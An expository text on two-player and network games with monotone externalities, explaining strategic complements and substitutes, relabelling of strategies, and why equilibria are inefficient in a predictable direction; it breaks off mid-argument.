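# Games with monotone externalities: when one player's choice always helps or always harms the other

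## What it means for one player's choice to help or harm another

A game has *monotone externalities* if a higher choice by one player always helps the other player or always harms them. When a shop raises its prices, the shop across the road gains customers, whatever its own prices are. When one fishing boat takes more fish, the other boats find fewer. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2022), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, describe such games as common in economics and list competition in prices, competition in quantities, contests and public goods as examples. Players who consider only their own results ignore their effect on others, so the direction of that effect is a guide to whether they end up doing too much or too little.

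### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each chooses a quantity between 0 and 1, and the more they bring to market between them, the lower the price: if firm $i$ makes $s_i$ and firm $j$ makes $s_j$, the price is $1 - s_i - s_j$. Production costs nothing. Firm $i$'s payoff is then its quantity times the price,

$$\pi_i(s_i, s_j) = s_i(1 - s_i - s_j).$$

This is a Cournot game, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed competition in quantities in 1838. It has the simplified form that Heller and Winter (2020) use in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*. A player's *strategy* is the number that player chooses, which here is a quantity but could also be a price, an effort or a contribution.

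How much should firm $i$ make? If its rival makes $s_j$, a little more output adds to firm $i$'s profit at the rate $1 - 2s_i - s_j$: the price of the extra units, less the fall in price on everything the firm already sells. Profit peaks where this marginal gain reaches zero, at

$$s_i = \frac{1 - s_j}{2}.$$

That quantity is firm $i$'s *best response* to $s_j$. It is 1/2, the monopoly quantity, if the rival makes nothing, and 1/4 if the rival makes 1/2.

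A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. This game has only one, in which each firm produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9. Neither firm can earn more by changing its quantity alone, but if both cut back to 1/4, the price would rise to 1/2 and each would earn 1/8. A change like this, which makes at least one player better off and none worse off, is a *Pareto improvement*.

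If firm $j$ raises its output from 1/3 to 1/2 while firm $i$ stays at 1/3, firm $i$'s profit halves from 1/9 to 1/18. Firm $i$'s best response also falls from 1/3 to 1/4, where it would earn slightly more, 1/16. The externality is the halved profit, and the shift in firm $i$'s best response is defined separately.

### Payoffs and incentives

The externality concerns how $\pi_i$ changes with $s_j$ while $s_i$ stays put. It is positive if

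$$\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial s_j} > 0 \quad \text{for every } s_i \text{ and } s_j,$$

and negative if the inequality always runs the other way. Either one makes the externality monotone. The important words are "for every $s_i$": player $i$ must gain (or lose) from a higher $s_j$ no matter what player $i$ happens to be doing. Halpern and colleagues put the same condition without calculus, by comparing any two strategies of the opponent with one's own strategy fixed, so their version also covers payoffs with kinks and jumps. In the Cournot game the derivative is $-s_i$. A firm with a lot to sell loses more from its rival's expansion than a firm with little to sell, but neither ever gains from it.

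Incentives depend on a different derivative. Strategies are *strategic complements* if a higher $s_j$ raises player $i$'s marginal gain from a higher $s_i$, and *strategic substitutes* if it lowers that marginal gain. In symbols, the sign that matters is that of the cross-derivative

$$\frac{\partial^2 \pi_i}{\partial s_i \, \partial s_j}.$$

The best response slopes up with complements and down with substitutes. Quantities in the Cournot game are substitutes because the cross-derivative is $-1$, and the best response falls by half a unit for each unit the rival adds. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) distinguish spillovers, which are interactions "at the level of payoffs", from complementarities, which are interactions "at the level of strategies".

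In the prisoner's dilemma, the choice that is better for one player is always worse for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version in which a prosecutor offers each of two robbers a deal for confessing. If your accomplice stays silent, you go free by confessing or get a token sentence by staying silent. If your accomplice confesses, you get early parole by confessing or a long prison term by staying silent. Whichever you choose, you are better off if your accomplice stays silent.

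Halpern and colleagues give a version with numbers. Two players who both cooperate get 10 each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector 11. Following Heller and Winter, one can turn a game with two actions into a game with numerical strategies by letting $s_i$ be the probability that player $i$ cooperates. The expected payoff then collapses to

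$$\pi_i = 1 - s_i + 10 s_j.$$

The opponent's cooperation raises a player's payoff by 10, whatever the player does. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1, whatever the opponent does. The externality is therefore large and positive, while the cross-derivative is zero. Each player's choice greatly affects the other's payoff but doesn't change the other's best response, which is always to defect.

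Two other well-known games have the same positive externality but different incentives. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or chase hares separately. Suppose each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both chase hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0 and the other gets 3. One hunter's choice of stag over hares then raises the other's payoff by 4 if the other hunts the stag and by 1 if the other chases hares. Both hunters gain more from choosing stag when the other does too, so the choices are strategic complements. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does, while a driver who swerves alone gets 1 and the other gets 4. One driver's swerve then raises the other's payoff by 2 if the other also swerves and by 4 if the other drives on. Because the swerve helps more when the other drives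 on, the choices are strategic substitutes.

Games with strategic complements or substitutes necessarily have externalities, as Potters and Suetens (2009) note in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, because if an opponent's strategy never affected a player's payoff, it couldn't affect that player's marginal payoff either. These externalities need not be monotone. A game can also have externalities without strategic complements or substitutes, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

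### What economists call it

Researchers have never settled on one name for these effects. Cooper and John, who studied how an economy can get stuck with high unemployment, called them positive and negative *spillovers*, and Vives and Vravosinos (2024) still do in their survey, *Strategic complementarity in games*. Eaton and Eswaran introduced *plain complements* and *plain substitutes* in 2002, and Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010) adopt these terms in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* because they find them more precise than "spillovers". The terms are also easy to misread. "Plain substitutes" means only that a higher strategy by one player hurts the other, so a game of plain substitutes can also be a game of strategic complements.

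Heller and Winter use the term *monotone externalities* and treat all such externalities as positive, because a negative one becomes positive when the strategy is redefined, for example as a Cournot firm's unused capacity instead of its output. They reserve "monotone game" for a game with monotone externalities in which each player's marginal payoff also moves in one direction with the opponent's strategy. Tarun Sabarwal's book *Monotone Games* (2021), however, is about strategic complements and substitutes, so readers have to check which quantity "monotone" describes and what it varies with.

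### Everywhere, or only along the best response

The strict definition excludes the Cournot game. A firm that produces nothing earns nothing whatever its rival does, so at $s_i = 0$ the derivative of its profit with respect to its rival's output is zero. This exception is harmless because a firm's best response is zero only if its rival produces a full unit, and economists routinely include the game anyway. But it raises the question of how much of the condition is needed.

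von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, gets by with less. There, each player's payoff has to be monotone in the opponent's choice only *along the player's own best response*. In the Cournot game a firm that always best-responds earns $\left(\frac{1 - s_j}{2}\right)^2$, which falls steadily as $s_j$ rises from 0 to 1. No exception at zero output is necessary.

When $s_j$ rises slightly and player $i$ adjusts, player $i$'s payoff changes because both $s_j$ and $s_i$ have moved. But player $i$ was already maximizing their payoff, so the small change in $s_i$ has almost no effect on it, which leaves only the direct effect of $s_j$. Economists call this the envelope theorem, and Cooper and John use it to show that with positive spillovers a best-responding player's payoff rises as everyone else does more. Von Stengel's condition therefore restricts the sign of the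 same derivative as the strict definition, but only along player $i$'s best-response curve.

Here is a game that passes the weaker test and fails the strict one. Two workshops make parts for the same machine, and $s_i$ is the quality of workshop $i$'s part. Each gains from the other's quality and loses from any mismatch:

$$\pi_i = s_j - (s_i - s_j)^2.$$

The best response is to match the other workshop's quality. A workshop that does so earns $s_j$, so it always gains when the other workshop improves. A workshop stuck at quality 0 earns $s_j - s_j^2$, which rises until $s_j$ reaches 1/2 and then falls, so further improvements by the other workshop harm it.

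The version one needs depends on which outcomes can occur. Von Stengel studies the payoff of a player who moves second. A sensible second mover always best-responds, so the sign only has to hold on the best-response curve. Halpern and colleagues study outcomes in which neither player is best-responding to the other, so the sign has to hold off the curve too.

### The four combinations

The sign of the externality and the slope of the best response are separate properties, so they can combine in four ways. *The elementary economics of social dilemmas* (Eaton 2004) describes a social dilemma as "a prisoners' dilemma in a continuous strategy space", and later writers have used Eaton's classification of such dilemmas by these two signs. The table gives an example of each combination, with a simple payoff for player $i$ that has those signs.

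| | Strategic complements (best response slopes up) | Strategic substitutes (best response slopes down) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive externality** | Price competition: $\frac{1}{2}s_i(1 + s_j - s_i)$ | Public good with diminishing returns: $2\sqrt{s_i + s_j} - s_i$ |
| **Negative externality** | Arms race or status spending: $-e^{s_j - s_i} - s_i$ | Quantity competition: $s_i(1 - s_i - s_j)$ |

The price game has two shops at opposite ends of a street, with customers who dislike walking spread evenly between them. When shop $j$ raises its price, some customers switch to shop $i$, which is the positive externality. Shop $i$ then has more customers to charge, so raising its own price becomes more profitable. Its best response to a price of $s_j$ is $(1 + s_j)/2$, as long as both shops have customers.

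An example of the public good is lighting on a lane that two neighbours share and pay to light. Each benefits from every light the other installs, but the tenth light adds less than the first, so the more one neighbour contributes, the less reason the other has to pay. With the payoff in the table, each neighbour wants the total to be exactly 1, so each reduces their contribution by the full amount the other adds.

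In the arms race, $e^{s_j - s_i}$ stands for the danger a country faces, which grows faster and faster as its enemy pulls ahead. More enemy weapons always harm the country, but they also make its own next weapon more valuable, and its best response is to match the enemy exactly. The same formula describes a race for status if $s_i$ is spending on cars or clothes meant to outshine the neighbours. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi use defence spending between enemy countries as their example of this combination of harm and strategic complements, and Potters and Suetens list both arms races and conspicuous consumption as cases of strategic complements.

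Textbooks tend to compare price competition with quantity competition, which are in opposite corners of the table and so differ in both signs. If people behave differently in the two games, the comparison alone can't show which sign is responsible. Potters and Suetens built laboratory games for all four cells to separate the effects of the two signs.

Some games with monotone externalities don't fit into a single cell. In a contest for a prize, a rival's effort always lowers one's chance of winning, but its effect on incentives varies. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi explain in a companion paper, *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (2010), that near the equilibrium of a standard contest the stronger player's best response slopes up and the weaker player's slopes down. The sign of the externality can also differ between the players. If one firm sets a price while its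 competitor sets a quantity, a higher price helps the competitor and a higher quantity hurts the price-setter. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi's definition can handle this case because it treats each player separately, whereas Halpern and colleagues require the same sign for both.

### Games that don't qualify

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One player, the matcher, wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the matcher and the opponent show heads. The matcher's expected payoff is $(2s_1 - 1)(2s_2 - 1)$, and its derivative with respect to $s_2$ is $2(2s_1 - 1)$. An opponent who shows heads more often therefore helps a matcher who leans towards heads and hurts one who leans towards tails. The direction of the effect depends on the matcher's own choice, which the definition forbids. Games without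 conflict can also violate the definition, as when drivers choose which side of the road to drive on and all want the same thing.

Matching pennies is also a zero-sum game, which means the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant $c$. Strictly monotone externalities make a zero-sum game almost trivial. Suppose that $\pi_1$ falls as $s_2$ rises, whatever $s_1$ is. Then $\pi_2 = c - \pi_1$ rises with $s_2$, so player 2's highest strategy is strictly better than every other, whatever player 1 does.

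Such a strategy is called *dominant*. By the same argument, player 1 also has a dominant strategy. With positive externalities, the dominant strategies are the lowest ones instead. The game is then like a tug-of-war in which pulling has no downside, so both sides pull as hard as they can.

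## What changes with the sign, and what is only labelling

Quantity competition and public goods have externalities of opposite signs, yet a single extra term turns one into the other. Take the Cournot payoff and add $s_j$, the other player's strategy:

$$s_i(1 - s_i - s_j) + s_j = (1 - s_i)(s_i + s_j).$$

The right-hand side describes a public-good game. Two flatmates each have a free day. Flatmate $i$ spends a fraction $s_i$ of the day fixing up the flat and the rest relaxing in it. Each flatmate's payoff is the time they spend relaxing multiplied by the total work the two have done. One flatmate's work helps the other unless the other works all day and has no time left to enjoy the result.

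The added term contains no $s_i$, so it doesn't affect player $i$'s marginal gain from raising $s_i$. In both games that gain is $1 - 2s_i - s_j$, the best response is $(1 - s_j)/2$, and everyone chooses 1/3 in equilibrium. But the two firms would both gain by cutting back together to 1/4, as before, while the flatmates would both gain by increasing together to 1/2, which would raise each one's payoff from 4/9 to 1/2.

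Suppose we add only part of the term, so that the payoff is $s_i(1 - s_i - s_j) + k s_j$ for some number $k$. Let $T = s_i + s_j$. The two payoffs sum to $T(1 + k - T)$, which is largest at $T = (1 + k)/2$. At equilibrium, $T = 2/3$ for every $k$. The table gives each player's payoff for three values of $k$.

| Added term | Both choose 1/4 | Both choose 1/3 (equilibrium) | Both choose 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
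| None ($k = 0$) | 1/8 | 1/9 | 0 |
| $s_j/3$ ($k = 1/3$) | 5/24 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| $s_j$ ($k = 1$) | 3/8 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

In the middle row, the players reach the highest possible total by each acting in their own interest. The externality there is $1/3 - s_i$, which is zero at the equilibrium and changes sign at that point, so it isn't monotone.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoff $1 - s_i + 10s_j$, the dilemma comes entirely from the last term. Without it, defecting is still the dominant strategy, but mutual defection gives both players their highest possible payoff. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) generalizes this to games with finitely many actions, using the *nonstrategic component* of each player's payoff, which is the part that depends only on what the other players do. If a game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, changing only this component can make the pure-strategy equilibria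 exactly the Pareto-efficient outcomes.

If people play a game once and care only about their own payoffs, the sign of the externality doesn't affect their equilibrium choices. It does affect how good those choices are for them and which direction they would both like to move in.

### Which changes leave best responses alone

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number also leaves best responses unchanged, as when someone counts in cents instead of dollars. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) considers rules that replace each payoff with a function of that payoff. It shows that the only such rules that preserve best responses in every game with finitely many actions are those that rescale payoffs this way, add terms that depend only on the opponents' strategies, or do both.

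Two games can still share best responses without being related in this way. The neighbours who light a shared lane, with payoff $2\sqrt{s_i + s_j} - s_i$, have the best response $1 - s_j$, and so do two firms with profit $s_i(1 - \frac{1}{2}s_i - s_j)$. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, use such overlaps to study public goods and competition between firms together. Games with the same best responses have the same equilibria, whatever their externalities, so finding the equilibria of one game gives those of the others.

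All this assumes that players respond to what they expect each other to do. A cautious player might instead choose the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, called a *maximin strategy*. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) points out that adding a term in the opponent's strategy can change maximin strategies but never the equilibria. The firms and the flatmates are an example. A firm does worst when its rival makes a full unit. Any further output would then make the price negative, so a cautious firm makes nothing. A flatmate does worst when the other does no work. The payoff is then $s_i(1 - s_i)$, so a cautious flatmate works half the day. The added term also matters to a player who moves first and can influence $s_j$, and to anyone who cares about the other player's payoff.

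### Measuring a strategy backwards

Relabelling changes the number that describes a player's choice but not the payoffs. If a firm can make up to $m$ units, its choice can be described by its output, $s_j$, or its unused capacity, $t_j = m - s_j$. Both numbers describe the same decision, but $t_j$ falls as $s_j$ rises, so a payoff's derivative with respect to $t_j$ has the opposite sign from its derivative with respect to $s_j$.

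Relabelling player $j$'s strategies in reverse order, while leaving player $i$'s unchanged, changes the sign of player $j$'s effect on player $i$'s payoff, $\partial \pi_i / \partial s_j$. Player $i$'s effect on player $j$'s payoff keeps its sign because $s_i$ has not been relabelled. Each player's cross-derivative is taken once with respect to $s_j$, so both cross-derivatives change sign, and so do the slopes of both best responses.

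For example, let firm 2 in the Cournot game report its unused capacity, $t_2 = 1 - s_2$, while firm 1 still reports its output. The payoffs become

$$\pi_1 = s_1(t_2 - s_1), \qquad \pi_2 = (1 - t_2)(t_2 - s_1),$$

and the best responses become $s_1 = t_2/2$ and $t_2 = (1 + s_1)/2$. Both slope up. In equilibrium $s_1 = 1/3$ and $t_2 = 2/3$, so firm 2 still makes 1/3 and both firms still earn 1/9. The textbook example of strategic substitutes is now a game of strategic complements, though nothing has happened in the market.

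If firm 1 also reports unused capacity, the cross-derivatives return to their original signs. Each payoff is now $(1 - t_i)(t_i + t_j - 1)$, so both externalities are positive and both best responses slope down again. The table records the signs at each stage.

| What the firms report | Firm 1's effect on firm 2 | Firm 2's effect on firm 1 | Slope of both best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for both | − | − | − |
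| Output for firm 1, unused capacity for firm 2 | − | + | + |
| Unused capacity for both | + | + | − |

Potters and Suetens relabelled both players' strategies to get laboratory games with opposite externalities and identical incentives. They let strategies run from 0 to 28 and put the equilibrium at the midpoint, 14, so it was the same number under either labelling.

Either adding $s_j$ to each firm's payoff or relabelling both firms' strategies turns the Cournot game into one with positive externalities and downward-sloping best responses, but the two resulting games differ. In the relabelled game, both firms gain by raising unused capacity together from 2/3 to 3/4, because this is the same cut in output as before and raises profit by the same amount. With $s_j$ added, that cut lowers both firms' payoffs.

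Relabelling can also turn the flatmates' game into a Cournot game like the firms', but with a larger market. Let $t_i = 1 - s_i$ be a flatmate's leisure. The payoff $(1 - s_i)(s_i + s_j)$ becomes $t_i(2 - t_i - t_j)$, so the price is 2 minus total output. The flatmates take too much leisure, just as the firms produce too much. Their problem can therefore be described either as too little of the helpful $s_i$ or as too much of the harmful $t_i$.

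### What no relabelling can change

Let $e_1$ be the sign of player 1's effect on player 2's payoff, $e_2$ the sign of player 2's effect on player 1's payoff, and $b_2$ the sign of the slope of player 2's best response. Relabelling player 1 flips $e_1$ and $b_2$. Relabelling player 2 flips $e_2$ and $b_2$. Either way exactly two of the three signs flip, so the product

$$e_1 \, e_2 \, b_2$$

stays the same. This is the *sign product* when player 2 is the one responding. With $b_1$ in place of $b_2$, it is the sign product when player 1 responds.

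When player 1 makes a change that helps player 2, player 2's response helps player 1 if the sign product is positive and hurts player 1 if it is negative. A Cournot firm that cuts its output helps its rival, but the rival responds by expanding, which hurts the first firm. A shop that raises its price helps its competitor, which responds by raising its own price, and this helps the first shop. These statements are true however one measures output or price.

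When the two externalities have the same sign, the sign product is just the sign of the slope. An arms race, with negative externalities and upward-sloping best responses, therefore has the same sign product as price competition. If we measure each country's choice by the weapons it refrains from building, the arms race matches price competition in every sign, but no relabelling gives it the signs of a Cournot game.

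This explains why Heller and Winter can assume positive externalities without leaving any cases out. If player $j$'s strategy harms player $i$, relabelling player $j$'s strategies makes that effect positive without changing the sign of player $i$'s effect on player $j$, so each player needs relabelling at most once. Two externalities and two slopes allow sixteen combinations of signs, but once both externalities are positive, only the slopes can differ. That leaves the three classes that Heller and Winter analyse. Both best responses slope up, both slope down, or one slopes up and the other down, a case they call *opposing differences*.

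The market in which one firm sets a price and the other a quantity belongs to the class with opposing differences. The price-setter responds to a higher quantity with a lower price, while the quantity-setter responds to a higher price by selling more. Measuring the quantity as unused capacity makes both externalities positive and reverses the slopes of both responses, which still have opposite signs.

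Heller and Winter call a strategy with a positive externality an "investment", so when they write that a Cournot firm invests more, they mean that it produces less.

### Three or more players

With more than two players, reversing the order of one player's strategies reverses the sign of that player's effect on all the others. Relabelling can therefore make every externality positive only if each player's strategy affects all the others in the same direction. This direction can differ between players, because one can relabel each player's strategies separately.

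Relabelling a player's strategies can't always make their effects on the other players have the same sign. Suppose a bar chooses how loudly to play its music, the café next door chooses its opening hours, and the language school upstairs chooses how many evening classes to run. Louder music brings customers to the café but disrupts the classes. If the bar's strategy is quietness instead, a higher strategy helps the school but harms the café.

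Wars with many armed groups can have the same structure. *Networks in Conflict* (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017) models the Second Congo War as a contest for territory and natural resources, using data on 80 groups from 1998 to 2010. In the model, a group's strength is its own fighting effort, plus a fraction $\beta$ of its allies' efforts, minus a fraction $\gamma$ of its enemies' efforts. Each active group's share of the prize is its strength divided by the total strength of all groups. So more fighting by one group strengthens its allies and weakens its enemies, and no relabelling can make both effects positive.

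As König and colleagues note, allies still compete for the same prize, so an ally's effort helps a group by adding to its strength but hurts it by adding to the total. Suppose group A has an ally, B, and the two have a common enemy, C. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1/4, the formula implies that more fighting by B increases A's share only while that share is below 1/4. Above that, more fighting by B reduces A's share. The externality isn't monotone, because its sign depends partly on how hard A itself is fighting.

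### Turning substitutes into complements on a network

Slopes are harder to change consistently than externalities, because each slope depends on how two players' actions are labelled. With two players, relabelling either player's actions turns strategic substitutes into strategic complements. With more players, it may be impossible to do this for every pair at once. *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (Neary 2026) works out exactly when this is possible in games where each player has two actions.

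Two players are linked if either one's action affects the other's incentives. Relabelling exactly one of them reverses the effect, while relabelling both leaves it unchanged because the two reversals cancel. Turning substitutes into complements everywhere therefore requires relabelling exactly one player on every link.

Neary proves that this is possible if and only if the network is *bipartite*, meaning that the players fall into two groups, such as buyers and sellers, and all links run between the groups. In such a network, one relabels everyone in one group. Any other network contains an odd cycle, which is a ring with an odd number of players. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl form a ring of three, and one relabels Ann but not Bob. The link between Bob and Carl then requires relabelling Carl, but then both players on the link between Carl and Ann have new labels. The same problem arises wherever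 one starts, and in any longer ring with an odd number of players. On a ring of four, relabelling every second player works.

Neary adds that the restriction to two actions isn't essential, since one can reverse any ordered set of actions in the same way. In Cournot competition between two firms, reversing the order of one firm's actions is therefore enough to produce strategic complements. But three firms that sell the same product form a ring of three, so no choice of labels produces strategic complements among them.

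When each player has two actions, a game of strategic complements always has an equilibrium in *pure strategies*, meaning that nobody randomizes. Neary shows that games of strategic substitutes have the same guarantee on bipartite networks and on no others. For example, if each player in a ring of three wants to do the opposite of the player before them, there is no such equilibrium, because the actions would have to alternate all the way round, which is impossible with an odd number of players. Other games of strategic substitutes on a ring of three do have one. If each of three neighbours will clear the snow from a shared path only when nobody else does, it is an equilibrium for one of them to clear it alone.

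Bramoullé and Kranton also arrive at bipartite networks, but by asking what happens in a game of strategic substitutes when one player gets a stronger reason to act. That player does more, the player's neighbours do less, the neighbours' neighbours do more, and so on. In most networks, these effects reach some players by several routes and partly cancel. The effects on each player all go in the same direction only in a bipartite network, where players on the same side as the first do more and players on the other side do less. Relabelling the other side's strategies explains this pattern, because it turns the game into one of strategic complements, in which everyone's strategy moves in the same direction.

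*On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2025) considers networks in which players want to match some of their neighbours and differ from others. If the players form two camps, and each wants to match their own camp and differ from the other, swapping the names of the two actions for one camp turns the whole game into one of matching. This doesn't work for matching pennies, because swapping the names for either player reverses what both of them want, so one still wants to match and the other to differ.

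### When the direction matters

Relabelling a strategy also reverses its limits. Bramoullé and Kranton show that if strategies can't go below zero but have no upper limit, strong enough complements can leave a game without an equilibrium, because each increase prompts another without end. With substitutes an equilibrium always exists, since nobody ever wants to do more than they would do alone. This is consistent with the claim that relabelling one of two players' strategies turns substitutes into complements, because the relabelled strategy has an upper limit and no lower one, so the two strategies can't both grow forever.

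Time can also make the direction matter, because a boat can't put back fish it has landed, even if its strategy is called "fish left in the sea". Relabelling doesn't change what happens to outsiders either. When two firms both hold back output, their customers pay more, whether each firm's strategy is labelled as output or as output withheld.

The wording can also affect how people play. Halpern and colleagues cite experiments in which people compete harder if they see a situation as competitive and cooperate more if they see it as cooperative, even when rational play is the same. Potters and Suetens therefore gave the choices in their laboratory games neutral names instead of calling them prices or quantities.

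## Why equilibrium is inefficient, and in which direction

In the price game between two shops on a street, shop $i$ earns $\frac{1}{2}s_i(1 + s_j - s_i)$ when it charges $s_i$ and the other charges $s_j$. In equilibrium both charge 1 and earn 0.5. If one shop raises its price to 1.1, it loses some customers to the other. Its own profit falls to 0.495, and the other shop's rises to 0.55. The second shop gains ten times what the first loses, or a hundred times if the price rise is only 0.01. If both shops charge 1.1, neither loses customers to the other and both earn 0.55.

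The same thing happens in any game with smooth payoffs and an *interior* equilibrium, in which neither player is at the lowest or highest strategy available. If the strategies change slightly, by $ds_1$ and $ds_2$, player 1's payoff changes by about

$$d\pi_1 = \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial s_1}\, ds_1 + \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial s_2}\, ds_2.$$

The first term is zero at the equilibrium, because otherwise player 1 would gain by moving a little up or down. That leaves only the externality, so both players gain if each moves slightly in the direction that helps the other. Both should do more if the externalities are positive and less if they are negative. If one firm sets a price and the other a quantity, the price should go up and the quantity down. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no Pareto improvement on it exists, so an equilibrium of this kind is never Pareto-efficient.

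This argument does not depend on the slopes of the best responses. Shops' prices are strategic complements and neighbours' contributions to a public good are strategic substitutes, yet both are too low in equilibrium.

Cooper and John prove a version for any number of identical players. Let $V(s_i, s)$ be the payoff of a player who chooses $s_i$ while everyone else chooses $s$. If all players raise their strategies together, each one's payoff changes at the rate $V_1 + V_2$, where $V_1$ is the effect of the player's own strategy and $V_2$ the effect of everyone else's. At a symmetric interior equilibrium $V_1 = 0$, so the rate is $V_2$, the externality. The equilibrium is therefore inefficient whenever $V_2$ isn't zero (Proposition 2). If $V_2$ is positive, some higher common strategy gives everyone a larger payoff (Proposition 3), and if it is negative, some lower one does.

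If both flatmates work a fraction $s$ of the day, each gets $2s(1-s)$, which is highest at $s = 1/2$. At 2/3 they are no better off than at the equilibrium of 1/3, and above 2/3 they are worse off than at equilibrium.

### A proof without calculus

The argument so far covers only small changes. Could a large change help both players even though one of them does much less? With positive externalities it can't. Let $(s_1^*, s_2^*)$ be an equilibrium, and compare it with any outcome $(s_1', s_2')$ in which player 2 does less, so that $s_2' < s_2^*$. Then

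$$\pi_1(s_1', s_2') < \pi_1(s_1', s_2^*) \le \pi_1(s_1^*, s_2^*).$$

The first inequality holds because player 2's strategy helps player 1, and the second because $s_1^*$ is a best response to $s_2^*$. So player 1 is worse off if player 2 does less, whatever $s_1'$ is. Likewise, player 2 is worse off if player 1 does less. In any Pareto improvement on an equilibrium, then, neither player does less than before. If best responses are unique, both must do strictly more, because a player who did more alone would be worse off. With negative externalities, neither player does more in a Pareto improvement.

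This proof works even if payoffs have kinks or jumps, strategies are whole numbers, or the equilibrium is at a corner (some player is choosing the lowest or highest strategy available). But it only limits where a Pareto improvement could be, and doesn't guarantee that there is one.

With three or more players, the conclusion is weaker. For everyone to gain, each player needs at least one of the others to do more, so at least two players must do more, but a third might do less. Suppose three flatmates take turns to cook, and one of them cooks badly. All three might be happier if the two good cooks cooked more often and the bad one less often, even though any dinner is better than none.

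### When an equilibrium is efficient anyway

At a corner, a player's payoff need not be flat, so a small change in strategy can cause a first-order loss. Suppose player $i$'s payoff is $1 - s_i + b s_j$, with strategies between 0 and 1. Both players choose 0, because raising one's own strategy lowers one's payoff by 1 per unit. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, $b$ is 10, so both would gain by cooperating. If $b$ is 1/2, the externality is still positive, but any increase in either strategy lowers the sum of the payoffs, so it can't make one player better off without hurting the other.

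Capacity limits can have the same effect. If neither Cournot firm can make more than 1/4, each would like to answer its rival's 1/4 with 3/8 but can only make 1/4, which is the output they would both have wanted to cut back to. Payoffs with a kink at the equilibrium are another exception, since a small move in either direction can then noticeably reduce the mover's payoff.

The argument also needs the externality to be nonzero at the equilibrium. In the Cournot game with $s_j/3$ added to each payoff, it is zero there, and the equilibrium is efficient.

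### The highest total payoff

"Both should do less" is a statement about Pareto improvements. The joint-payoff maximum, which makes the sum of the payoffs as large as possible, can look quite different. Suppose that two buskers play within earshot of each other, and that busker $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = s_i\left(1 - s_i - \tfrac{3}{2}s_j\right)$$

by playing at volume $s_i$. In equilibrium both play at 2/7 and earn about 0.08. If they agree to play equally loudly, the best volume is 1/5, at which each earns 0.1.

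But the two payoffs sum to $T - T^2 - s_1 s_2$, where $T$ is the total volume. This sum is largest when one busker is silent and the other plays at 1/2, which brings in 0.25 instead of 0.2. At this maximum, one busker plays louder than in equilibrium, even though the externality is negative. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the silent busker earns nothing and so is worse off. If they split the takings equally, each gets 0.125, but the original game doesn't allow one to pay the other. Cooper and John's benchmark would miss this arrangement because they compare only outcomes in which everyone chooses the same strategy.

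### When everyone prefers the same equilibrium

In Cooper and John's setting, with identical players and continuous best responses, a game can have more than one symmetric equilibrium only if strategies are complements over some range (Proposition 1). The complementarity must also be strong enough that, at some point, a player responds to an increase by everyone else with an increase at least as large.

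If one equilibrium is higher than another for every player, the sign of the externality determines which is better. Let $y$ and $z$ be equilibria with $y_1 \ge z_1$ and $y_2 \ge z_2$. With positive externalities,

$$\pi_1(y_1, y_2) \ge \pi_1(z_1, y_2) \ge \pi_1(z_1, z_2).$$

Suppose externalities are positive and $y$ is a higher equilibrium than $z$. Player 1 can't gain by switching from $y_1$ to $z_1$ while player 2 chooses $y_2$, and can't gain when player 2 then drops to $z_2$. The same is true for player 2, so both do at least as well at $y$ as at $z$. With negative externalities, the same argument starting from $z$ shows that both do at least as well at $z$. Cooper and John's Proposition 4 is the version of this result for symmetric equilibria with positive externalities.

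The proof doesn't use strategic complements, but they help rank the equilibria. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that a broad class of games with strategic complements always has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, with all the others in between. With positive externalities, the largest is the best equilibrium for everyone and the smallest is the worst. Complements also make the sign of the externality easier to check, because the effect of $s_j$ on player $i$ increases with $s_i$. If the effect is positive at player $i$'s lowest strategy, it is positive everywhere.

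The arms race with payoff $-e^{s_j - s_i} - s_i$ shows how much worse one equilibrium can be than another. Each country's best response is to match the other, so any equal level of arms is an equilibrium, and at level $s$ each country gets $-1 - s$. Each gets $-11$ when both have 10 units of arms and $-1$ when both have none. Both countries prefer the equilibrium without arms, but neither can reach it by disarming alone. Cooper and John call this a *coordination failure*. They were studying low-output economies in which each firm or worker would do more if the others did.

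Even the best equilibrium is usually inefficient. Milgrom and Roberts note that with smooth payoffs and positive externalities, everyone would gain if all players raised their actions slightly above it, unless it is already at the upper limit of what they can do. In the arms race, the best equilibrium is efficient only because a country can't have fewer than zero weapons.

If some players gain and others lose when the other players choose higher strategies, the largest equilibrium is the best equilibrium for those who gain and the worst for those who lose. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of adopting a new technology. Users whom the old technology served badly prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption, while users it served well prefer the one with the least.

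### When players want different equilibria

With strategic substitutes, two players never agree on which equilibrium is better, as long as their best responses are unique. Let $y$ and $z$ be two equilibria with $y_1 > z_1$. Player 2 responds to more by doing less, so $y_2 < z_2$. (The two can't be equal, because player 1's unique best response would then be the same in both equilibria.) With positive externalities,

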